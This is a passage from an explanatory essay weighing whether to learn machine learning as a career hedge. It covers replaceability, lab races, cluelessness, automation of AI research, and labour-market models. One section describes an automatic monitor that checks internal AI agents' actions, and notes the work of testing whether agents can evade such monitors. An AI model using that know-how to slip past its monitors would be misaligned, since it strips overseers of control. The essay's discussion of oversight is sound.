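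A person can lower d before they get an offer. 80,000 Hours advises people who join AI companies to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave. Todd recommends written commitments to friends who are willing to criticise, because standards slip gradually. Before he started, Carlsmith said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public roughly as much as he wanted. A test like this is useful because other people can see when it has failed, while a promise to leave if the company becomes reckless is much easier to reinterpret.

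### If someone else would take the job

How much difference someone makes by taking a harmful job depends on how easily the employer could find other people to do it. Many people say the difference is small because somebody else would take the job.

In a simple model of a labour market, let D be the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and S the percentage by which the number of people willing and able to do the work grows. When one more person enters the field, pay falls slightly and some others leave or never join. Total employment rises by

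D / (D + S)

of a person. If talent is scarce, higher pay attracts few new workers and S is small. With D = 1 and S = 0.25, the newcomer adds 0.8 of a worker. If talent is plentiful and S is 9, they add only 0.1.

Replacement also reduces the good a person does in a helpful job. If it reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, the threshold for d stays at 0.75. Replacement changes the decision only when talent is scarcer for one kind of job than the other. The table applies these two fractions to the illustration.

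| Talent for helpful jobs | Talent for harmful jobs | Value of the skill | Negative when d is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | 36 − 48d | 0.75 |
| Scarce | Plentiful | 36 − 6d | Never |
| Plentiful | Scarce | 4.5 − 48d | 0.09 |
| Plentiful | Plentiful | 4.5 − 6d | 0.75 |

People who appeal to replaceability usually have the second row in mind, but a beginner may be closer to the third. *I got into AI at the worst time possible* says that AI safety organisations usually reported 400 to 700 applications per job when they rejected its author. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring at frontier companies as signs that those companies are short of talent.

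Application counts exaggerate the competition, because one person can apply to dozens of jobs and many applicants may not be qualified. In the same interview with Todd, the host, Nathan Labenz, said that METR was desperately trying to find people. Safety organisations can have far too many beginners and far too few experienced researchers, so a person may move from the third row to the first as their skills improve.

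The model also treats workers as equally good. 80,000 Hours notes that a job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate. If they would do 20% more, that difference remains even if the employer could fill the job the next day. In a harmful job, a more productive worker does more harm. The displaced candidate also takes up other work, which could be safety research or a job with a less careful competitor. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

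### How small contributions add up

Even someone whose place nobody else would fill might think their contribution too small to matter. One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large ML conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would increase the number by only 1/6,000. If 6,000 researchers together produce a year's progress in a year, each brings transformative AI forward by about an hour and a half per year of work.

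Even an effect that small can matter, because the whole world bears the consequences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting AI a year earlier raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each researcher would then add about a 1 in 600,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to roughly 14,000 expected deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people.

Another commenter on the former cybersecurity worker's essay defended taking a temporary job in capabilities, arguing that one person's share of the work is small. The commenter thought that ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If so, a year of average capabilities work takes away about a tenth of a person-year of safety work, and someone who then spends a year on safety does ten times as much good as harm. The arithmetic is right for an average researcher, but someone 20 times as productive would take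 away two person-years. The argument also leaves out the time that governments and the public need to prepare, and it assumes that the person moves to safety afterwards. 80,000 Hours is wary of arguments like this because people can use them to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't think they are always wrong.

A race can develop even if everyone in it would prefer to go slower. Suppose 1,000 engineers each gain 10 units by joining a company, and each one's work does 20 units of harm, spread evenly over all 1,000. An engineer who joins gains 10 and suffers only 0.02 from their own work, so all 1,000 join. Each then suffers 20 from everyone's work combined and ends up with −10. An engineer who refused would be 9.98 worse off still and would barely slow the race.

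The same problem exists between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. Employees of frontier companies made this point in the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

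The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Carlsmith and Coxon. Several signers worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, and few jobs are closer to capabilities work.

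In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a signer from OpenAI who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now said, "I kind of wish it was harder." Zvi also quotes an estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind had signed at the time. The estimate relies on LinkedIn for staff numbers, and Zvi thought that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed. Most employees hadn't signed. The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later, so the list doesn't show how many of them wanted to slow down right away.

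An Anthropic employee has argued that too many of the people in the AI race don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. If Anthropic dropped out, the employee thinks, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If so, voluntary agreement would be much harder than in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone prefers that all slow down together. Even so, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. Signing a statement or supporting such an agreement may do more to slow a race than one engineer can by refusing to join.

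### The dispute over working at AI companies

Carlsmith thinks AI safety needs people inside the companies, even though he sees at least a 10% chance that the technology they are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for superintelligence. But he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because frontier companies are unusually well placed to do things such as share credible evidence of danger and show others what good safety practice looks like. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall.

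He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, and it has the same weakness, because it depends on how much more slowly or less carefully the others would have worked, which nobody can observe.

Joe Rogero takes the opposite view. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. In a June 2025 post, he wrote that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier company. He thinks most safety work there enables or excuses building ever more powerful systems without solving the hard problems. He also doubts the value of joining to raise the alarm, because he expects companies to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff and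 thinks a whistleblower probably gets only one chance. This seems a strong argument against a recently trained student joining a company to influence it from within, but a weaker one against Carlsmith, who joined with an established reputation and a specific project.

But Rogero isn't against learning ML. He puts policy and technical governance first, and suggests organisations such as METR and Redwood Research for people who already have ML skills. He also thinks anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier company could already do good research elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, considers frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital in AI.

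The advice from 80,000 Hours falls between the two. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effects include speeding up transformative AI, with possible exceptions when the work seems to reduce risk by more than the speed-up adds. It recommends certain jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and advises against most other jobs at AI companies unless people trust a company's leadership enough to want it to succeed. It also mentions two ways faster progress might reduce risk. Progress now could make later progress less sudden, since computing power may keep growing even if AI research stands still. Faster progress at a careful company may also keep less careful ones from taking the lead.

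People who see faster AI progress as good in itself would reverse the sign of the effect. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" assured accelerationist followers, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that they were still on the same side about "eliminating death and disease". The employee also promised to oppose a permanent pause and any approval process that nobody could ever satisfy. Someone with these hopes might count the −300 in the illustration as a large gain, and might think a safety researcher did harm if their caution delayed a useful model.

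The gap between these views depends partly on numbers. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If transformative AI could end all deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it a year earlier would save those people. Someone who counted only people alive today should then accept up to about 0.7 percentage points of extra extinction risk for each year gained. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and an extra year of preparation would cut it by a tenth, or one percentage point. On average, the extra year would then save slightly more lives than would be lost by waiting. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less extra risk, and someone who thinks a year's delay would hardly reduce the risk should want to go faster.

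Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement about joining AI companies depends on how likely people think a disaster is. Those who think disaster is very likely, and that alignment research has little hope of preventing it, tend to see an indefinite pause as the only option. People who think humanity will probably avoid disaster are much keener on working at the companies to improve humanity's chances.

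Both sides can point to people who have left AI companies. Todd said that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had quit over the years, and that people who disagree with their company's mission usually last only a couple of years. To Rogero, such departures suggest that commercial incentives have already won. But 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells current employees that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear, and names former OpenAI staff who used theirs. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. These hand-picked successes suggest that people can do a lot after leaving, but they don't show how often that happens or how much the same people sped up AI while they were there.

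### When even the sign is unknown

A person could read all these arguments and still not know whether their work would do more good than harm. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman imagined a bandit who, a hundred generations ago in what is now southern Germany, spared a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. People can foresee only a tiny part of what follows from their actions, and Lenman thought this was a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences.

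In 2016, Hilary Greaves replied that many such cases are less troubling than they look. Helping someone across the road might eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. If we have no reason to think one is more likely to do so, these possibilities cancel out and we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit. She called this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with because we have good reasons to expect large effects in either direction and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

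Taking an ML course will change whom a person meets and perhaps which children are born, but these effects are a case of simple cluelessness, so the person can ignore them. Taking a job at a frontier company seems much closer to complex cluelessness. The employee might prevent a disaster or hasten one, and the arguments about races, replacement and sudden progress don't cancel out just because they support different conclusions.

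Suppose d is 0.75 and the person can say only that p, the probability of the harmful case, is between 0.1 and 0.3, while the good case keeps its probability of 0.3. The skill is then worth 45 − 225p, which ranges from −22.5 to 22.5. A person willing to settle on a single best guess can still choose. If that guess is p = 0.15, for example, the skill is worth 11.25. Some philosophers think that evidence this poor doesn't justify a single number, and that either choice is then permissible, which gives the person very little guidance. Adding 1 to the skill's value wouldn't settle the choice, because the range would still include zero.

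Refusing the job doesn't avoid the problem, because whatever the person does instead also has unpredictable effects. Assigning 0 to leaving the skill unused is a convenient assumption. But the person can look for work that seems good under most of the views they take seriously. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems against theft is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that working in its communications department is not always beneficial. Testing models at an independent organisation may be another example, although a company could use the tests to improve its products. Given the uncertainty, Todd wants a portfolio of efforts, with some people building support for an international pause and others preparing for a future without one. This approach is more useful to a movement than to an individual, who can usually do only one of these jobs at a time. An individual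 can still choose the part that seems most neglected and suits them best.

Getting better at telling the cases apart also raises the value of the skill, by 10.5 for every ten percentage points of accuracy under the original probabilities. A basic ML course barely affects when transformative AI arrives, and it may help a person see whether a supposed safety project would mainly make a product more useful. While the larger question is still open, they can take the course and turn down jobs that depend on the answer.

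## How long the skill keeps its value

Learning ML now works as a hedge only if the skill is still worth something when AI timelines and outcomes become clearer. The skill could lose its value because AI systems learn to do the work or because the methods change, but neither is likely to happen to the whole skill at once. An ML researcher writes and debugs training code, runs experiments, uses mathematics, chooses questions, judges results and increasingly directs AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). AI has so far made the most progress on the parts where a computer can check the result.

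### Code and experiments

Writing code by hand has probably lost the most value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not quality.

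AI is also automating more debugging. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take a person two to three days. Anthropic chose this example because it went well. Across the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

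AI can also run experiments when the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so a 52-times speed-up here does not mean real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with a skilled person is more informative because the person and the model have the same task.

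Companies that sell AI benefit from reporting impressive numbers, and outsiders can rarely check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises the concern that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. But one of the few outside tests is consistent with what Anthropic reports about engineering.

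In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and credits for renting chips to train models. The submissions' authors then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

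The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. People had to repair one bug in the software around the model. They also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation or policy, had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. A student could easily make the same mistake and underestimate how much of the engineering AI can already do.

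### Choosing questions and judging results

The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave 2 to the one about the personas that language models adopt and 1 to the one about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors', but dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

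Someone with a little statistical training could have caught the main mistake. Suppose three ideas all work, but each test is so small that it detects a working idea only 30% of the time. The chance of wrongly rejecting all three is 0.7³, or 34%. If each test detects a working idea 80% of the time, that chance falls below 1%. After trying a few signals from inside a model that failed, one agent concluded that no signal of that kind could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

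The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found most damning, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave them all similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats.

Anthropic's agents did far better on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to measure their progress by, which probably explains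 much of the difference in results.

Models' judgement may also be improving on work that has no score. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen poorly. In 127 other moments when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Good researchers therefore still had a large advantage last spring, but a beginner probably makes fewer strong choices.

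The advantage could disappear quickly if AI reviewers turn out to be reliable, because developers could then train agents to satisfy them. Fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews never produced an acceptance. The papers were bad enough that a reliable reviewer would have rejected them, so Kirgis and his co-authors can't tell whether the reviewer was reliable or would have rejected any paper.

Their study also covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, but stronger models have since come out, and Kirgis and his co-authors plan to test some of them. Someone who studies ML mainly to develop research judgement is relying on those models doing fairly poorly too.

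The value of mathematics is harder to assess. AI can already solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, so someone who learns mathematics only to calculate is competing with a much faster system. But people in ML also use mathematics to notice that a result can't be right or that an experiment was too small to show anything. This is part of judging results, and will probably stay valuable for about as long as the rest of that skill.

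### How much of the work people still do

Directing agents is the part of the job that has grown. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

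According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people had done them, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The method probably misses work that isn't written down, such as a lunch conversation about what to try next. The rise from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates the change, because a task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it counts in full.

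Estimates of the overall speedup are much lower than the figures for code. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the real figure at about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

METR's November report instead measured how fast Anthropic's models improve. It estimated that this pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it is based on tasks that are easy to check automatically. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal Slack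 polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Before publication, Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removal partly by saying the details could help others go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the report.

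Speeding up some tasks a lot can speed up a whole project only modestly, because the other tasks take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Suppose AI does half of a project eight times as fast and doesn't change the other half. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half now takes 89% of the time, so anyone who can speed it up has become much more useful.

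Anthropic has already run into this with code review, which became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. But people tend to automate bottlenecks too. Claude now reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Partial and full automation

AI can raise the pay for a job while it does only part of the work, but can make the job nearly worthless once it does everything. Suppose a job consists of three one-hour tasks and AI becomes able to do one of them at almost no cost. A worker can now finish in two hours instead of three, and so produces 1.5 times as much in the same time. If competition leads sellers to pass on the savings, the price falls and customers buy more.

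Let A be the factor by which output per hour rises, and E the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Let S, as before, be the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Pay is then multiplied by

A^((E − 1)/(E + S)).

Pay rises if E is above 1 and falls if E is below 1. The table starts from pay of 100 an hour and sets S at 1. In the last row, AI can do the whole job for 6.

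| Tasks AI can do | Output per hour | Pay if E = 2 | Pay if E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 1.5 | 114 | 87 |
| Two | 3 | 144 | 69 |
| All three | 3 with AI's help | At most 6 | At most 6 |

The ceiling of 6 applies because a person who leaves two tasks to AI still needs an hour for the third, and nobody will pay more for that hour than AI charges for the whole job. When E is 2, pay peaks just before it collapses. High salaries for ML researchers therefore show that people are still needed for some part of the work, but not how soon that will end.

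In *What's Still Worth Learning in a World With AI?*, Young (2025) gives the example of cars, which automation made affordable. Demand rose so much that the industry employed more people. Demand for ML work may also rise strongly as automation makes it cheaper, because a better model is worth so much to the company that owns it. But experiments also need computing power, and if researchers are already waiting for chips, making the researchers faster will mostly lengthen the queue.

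The average worker in this model may be a poor guide for a student. A newcomer may be able to do only the first of the three tasks, while an experienced colleague can do them all. Once AI can do the first task, the colleague's pay rises, but the newcomer has no other task to offer an employer. Young also describes the opposite possibility, that AI helps the weakest workers most and narrows the gap in pay. ChatGPT had this effect in one experiment on writing tasks.

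Falling pay matters less to someone whose aim is to do good. Output per hour rises by half when AI does the first task, whether E is 2 or 0.5. A safety researcher could therefore get more done while earning less, as long as someone still funds the work. But AI also helps capabilities researchers, so safety research may speed up only enough to keep pace with them.

### Jobs for newcomers

So far, companies seem to be responding to AI more by cutting hiring than by dismissing staff. On 23 November, Anthropic published a report on 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026), employees had lost jobs to automation at only two. About two thirds said they had cut hiring because of AI, while ten had increased it. Five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. All 58 had chosen to buy AI and were talking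 to the company that sold it to them, so the proportions probably don't hold for employers in general.

A hiring cut barely affects the total number of jobs at first. Suppose a company has 100 employees and normally replaces the ten who leave each year. If it replaces only five, its workforce shrinks by 5% that year, but the number of openings falls by half. This may be why early studies seemed to disagree. Young's summary from November 2025 cites Yale research that found almost no visible effect on employment about three years after ChatGPT's release. It also cites a Stanford report that found employment had fallen among early-career workers in fields exposed to AI, such as programming, but risen among people aged 30 and over. Both findings make sense if companies keep their existing staff and stop recruiting beginners.

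Other things besides AI could hurt beginners in this way. Technology companies that hired too many people in a boom, or that find it harder to borrow, also tend to cut junior hiring first. Remote work could have a similar effect, because a new employee learns less from colleagues who work from home. Jobs done on a computer are both the easiest to do remotely and among the most exposed to AI, so comparing exposed jobs with other jobs mixes the two effects. Comparing computer jobs that moved to people's homes with similar jobs that stayed in offices would help separate them.

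Timing also helps show whether AI caused a decline in junior programming jobs. Even at Anthropic, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the merged code before February 2025. If these jobs became scarce in 2022 or 2023, AI that writes code can't have been the main cause, unless employers were acting on what they expected it to do later. A decline that speeds up in 2025 and 2026 fits AI much better. Employers' stated reasons are useful too, but a company looks better if it attributes a hiring freeze to AI rather than to poor sales.

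Students have started to react. A former principal engineer on Google Docs writes in an Observer opinion piece that enrolment is slipping at some of the top computer science programmes, but gives no figures. If this continues, someone who starts studying now will compete with fewer graduates in four years. That helps only if the jobs still exist, and some of the missing students may have switched to ML.

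The same piece says that Meta reportedly paid some software engineers base salaries of up to $450,000 last year. It stresses that such pay is reserved for people with years of experience, so beginners shouldn't expect to earn that much. Junior applicants for AI safety jobs already face hundreds of competitors, and the hiring managers MATS interviewed thought automation was raising the standard further. On this evidence, prospects seem fairly good for people who already have strong ML skills and rather bad for people who would need two or three years to get them.

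### Which parts to learn

ML methods go out of date even when AI doesn't take over the work. Suppose that knowing a particular software tool loses half its value every year, while knowing statistics loses half its value every ten years. If a skill loses value at a rate δ and transformative AI arrives at a hazard rate h, a person can expect the equivalent of

1/(h + δ)

years of use at full value. At h = 0.1, that is 1.3 years for the tool and 5.9 for statistics. At h = 0.3, it is 1.0 and 2.7. The half-lives are made up, but the advantage of durable knowledge shrinks with any similar numbers, here from 4.7 times to 2.7. People who expect AI soon therefore have more reason to learn whatever is useful now.

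An engineer writing in Observer argues that students should learn fundamentals, because universities can't keep up with a field that reinvents itself about every six months, and the agent software students learn in their first year will be gone by the time they graduate. An understanding of algorithms and how a computer executes instructions will last longer, and it helps people recognise when AI has made a mistake. The engineer compares this to long division, which schools still teach even though everyone has a calculator, because working through it teaches children how numbers behave. The argument seems right for a student with ten years ahead of them, but weaker for someone who expects to have two.

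*Learning in the Age of AI*, an essay from late 2025, gives another reason to learn things that AI already does better. Every beginner starts with skills that AI has mastered, but those skills may lead to others that it lacks. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, which would leave the skills with no practical value. The argument can also fail much sooner. If a student needs four years to reach a level of judgement that AI reaches in two, and AI keeps improving at least as fast as the student, the student never overtakes it, even while the best human researchers are still ahead.

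One LessWrong writer recommended that people learn mathematics only when they need it. For example, someone who comes to suspect that a piece of ML research requires type theory can learn type theory then. Learning it in advance takes time away from reading ML papers. The writer thought people too easily justify studying a subject by saying it might be useful, when they should ask whether it is the most useful thing they could learn next.

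A critic replied that this depends on recognising what one needs to understand, and how deeply. The critic also thought that research with a significant impact requires near-expert knowledge of at least one relevant topic, and warned that people may put off a subject because they find it hard. The first objection seems the most serious. A person who has never heard of statistical power wouldn't think to look it up, and would probably accept an agent's negative result even if it came from a very small experiment.

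AI assistants make it more attractive to learn things as needed, since they can explain an unfamiliar idea in minutes. But they can also fill a gap in a student's knowledge without the student ever noticing it. A sensible compromise is to learn enough about statistics and model training to spot a bad experiment, and leave specialised mathematics until a project requires it. Specific tools can wait too, because a person who learns one just before using it learns the newest version.

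### Directing AI researchers

Shlegeris imagined leading a research group made up of AIs, which would require knowing some topic very well. One of his examples was supervising AIs that make huge numbers of decisions. If a company can check only 0.1% of those decisions, it needs someone who knows which ones to check.

Anthropic now has this problem. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reach a person.

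Shlegeris was therefore right about which kind of skill would become useful. People need to understand ML well to design monitors, test whether agents can evade them and decide which 50 cases deserve attention. But a small team can set the rules for 30,000 agents, so there may be few such jobs. They could be very important and still not make ML a safe career for most students.

How long people will be useful in this role is unclear. Young borrows a comparison with chess from the economist Tyler Cowen. For a while after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Now human input probably makes the moves worse. Young expects the period of cooperation to last longer in most jobs, because they involve many different tasks. ML research involves more tasks than chess does, but AI companies are trying much harder to automate it than most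 other jobs.

Another view is that people should wait, because later tools will need less skill. Someone on LessWrong suggested spending ten hours a week learning to work with language models, even if the models didn't yet save that much time. A commenter objected that models were getting better at guessing what people want, so hard-won tricks would soon be useless. On this view, if models become extremely powerful, nobody will need special skills to use them, and if they don't, the models will be worth less in future, so people should invest less in learning to use them now.

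The commenter's two cases leave out a long period in which models are very useful but still need competent supervision. A skill that stays useful for only a year can also be worth learning. Someone who studies 10 hours a week for 10 weeks and then saves 5 hours a week recovers the 100 hours in 20 weeks. The commenter's argument is also about using AI tools, so it applies less strongly to understanding how models work.

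Events since then have supported both sides. The person who suggested practising gave the example of learning to cope with waits of one to ten minutes while a model worked. The commenter guessed that these waits were temporary, and that future models would finish shallow tasks at once and take hours over deep ones. Agents now work for hours at a time, so being good at using five-minute gaps is much less useful. But the person who suggested practising also recommended learning to run several AI projects in parallel and to recognise tasks that aren't worth delegating, and both of those skills have become more useful.

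### Learning with an AI assistant

AI has also made ML easier to learn. At any hour, a student can ask an AI why a program fails, get an explanation at the right level and request another exercise. Not long ago, this required a private tutor. In the timing model, faster learning shortens the best length of study and improves the result.

The same assistant can also do the exercise for the student, who then has a working program but may have learned very little. Productivity studies can't show how serious this is, because they measure what people produce with AI, not what they could do or notice without it. One Anthropic employee said that on good days everything seemed automated and better than they would ever be, but on days when everything broke, they realised they had "no idea" what they had been up to anymore. This is a single remark, from someone who presumably already knew how to program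 before Claude could.

AI also takes over the work that beginners used to learn from. One law firm in Anthropic's customer report found that junior lawyers were learning less about drafting because AI wrote some of the first drafts. It now has junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. The accounting firm KPMG expects AI to do much of the routine audit testing that used to train its juniors, and teaches new recruits to decide when to trust a machine's output. The Observer piece proposes a similar apprenticeship for programmers, but argues that supervision builds real judgement only in people who have also done the work by hand.

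These arrangements depend on an employer who is willing to pay for training. Someone studying alone gets the AI's draft but has no senior colleague, and may also lose contact with other people who could help. Another Anthropic employee observed that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now ask Claude, which is faster but means less collaboration. MATS alumni often named connections and references among the main benefits of their programme, and a student who never needs to ask a person for help may miss those benefits.

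AI can even make a first course less informative. In the staged illustration, the course cost 10 and was right about the student 80% of the time, which made the plan worth 8.4. Suppose an assistant halves the cost to 5, but also carries some weak students through, so that the course is right only 70% of the time. The plan is then worth

73 × 0.7 − 45 = 6.1.

The cheaper course is worse overall, and would be better only if its accuracy stayed above about 73%.

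A student can avoid much of this by trying each problem alone first, then asking for hints before answers. They can also try to rebuild last week's program from a blank file without the assistant. If they can't, the assistant probably did more of the exercise than they thought.

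## Whether the skill insures against anything

A skill can stay valuable for years without insuring anyone against anything. It is a hedge only if it pays in the futures where its owner would otherwise do badly. Let w be what a person would have in a given future without the skill, and s what the skill adds. If variance is a fair measure of risk, then

Var(w + s) = Var(w) + Var(s) + 2 Cov(w, s),

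and learning the skill makes the person safer only if Cov(w, s) is below −Var(s)/2. The skill has to do well when everything else does badly, by enough to outweigh its own ups and downs. A skill whose pay has nothing to do with the rest of someone's income adds some risk, though it may well be worth having for the money.

### Five futures

Todd told 80,000 Hours that today's methods might stop yielding progress fairly soon and that scaling up computing power might become too expensive, after which progress could stall for several decades. In that case, ML would be one decent technical skill among many, and a student would have plenty of time to use it. But AI also wouldn't be threatening most people's current jobs, so they would have the least need for the extra pay.

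An investment bust would probably hurt ML workers more than most people. In the week ending 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the fall as a judgment on how companies pay for AI, and thinks the technology can thrive even if many of its backers fail. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the giant American cloud providers now spend more cash than they bring in, and increasingly borrow the difference. ML salaries depend on the same funding. The skill's value might recover within a few years, but someone who had just quit a job to study would be looking for work in the meantime.

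Learning ML is most valuable if automation is gradual, because ML pay can keep rising until AI does nearly all of the work. Gradual automation would be bad for some other workers. Todd points out that most people need their accounts done only once a year, so if AI cuts the price by 90%, they will mostly spend less on accounting. An accountant who had learned ML would have a hedge against this, provided that someone would hire a beginner.

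If full automation comes quickly, ML engineers will lose their jobs along with accountants. In Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd said that AI might automate ML engineering at about the same time as everything else, so an engineer might have no reason to leave the field "until the end". That makes ML look fairly good compared with other computer work, but ML skills offer no protection once computer work is gone.

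If AI kills everyone, no plan helps. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who fear a catastrophe should bet against the stock market. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum found that this helps only if markets crash while there is still time to spend the winnings. The bet is also expensive to maintain for years. One fund that profits from market turmoil lost 90% of its value in about five years. In a lesser catastrophe, such as a war, a nurse or plumber would probably be more useful to their neighbours than an ML engineer. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, suggests having a safe place to go outside the cities and building a supportive community.

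### Three plans and four rules

The table gives invented scores for how well a person lives under three plans. Regret is the gap between a plan's score in a given future and the highest score of any plan in that future.

| Plan | Plateau | Gradual automation | Fast full automation | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study ML | 50 | 100 | 10 | 53.3 | 10 | 35 |
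| Train for work with people or hands | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
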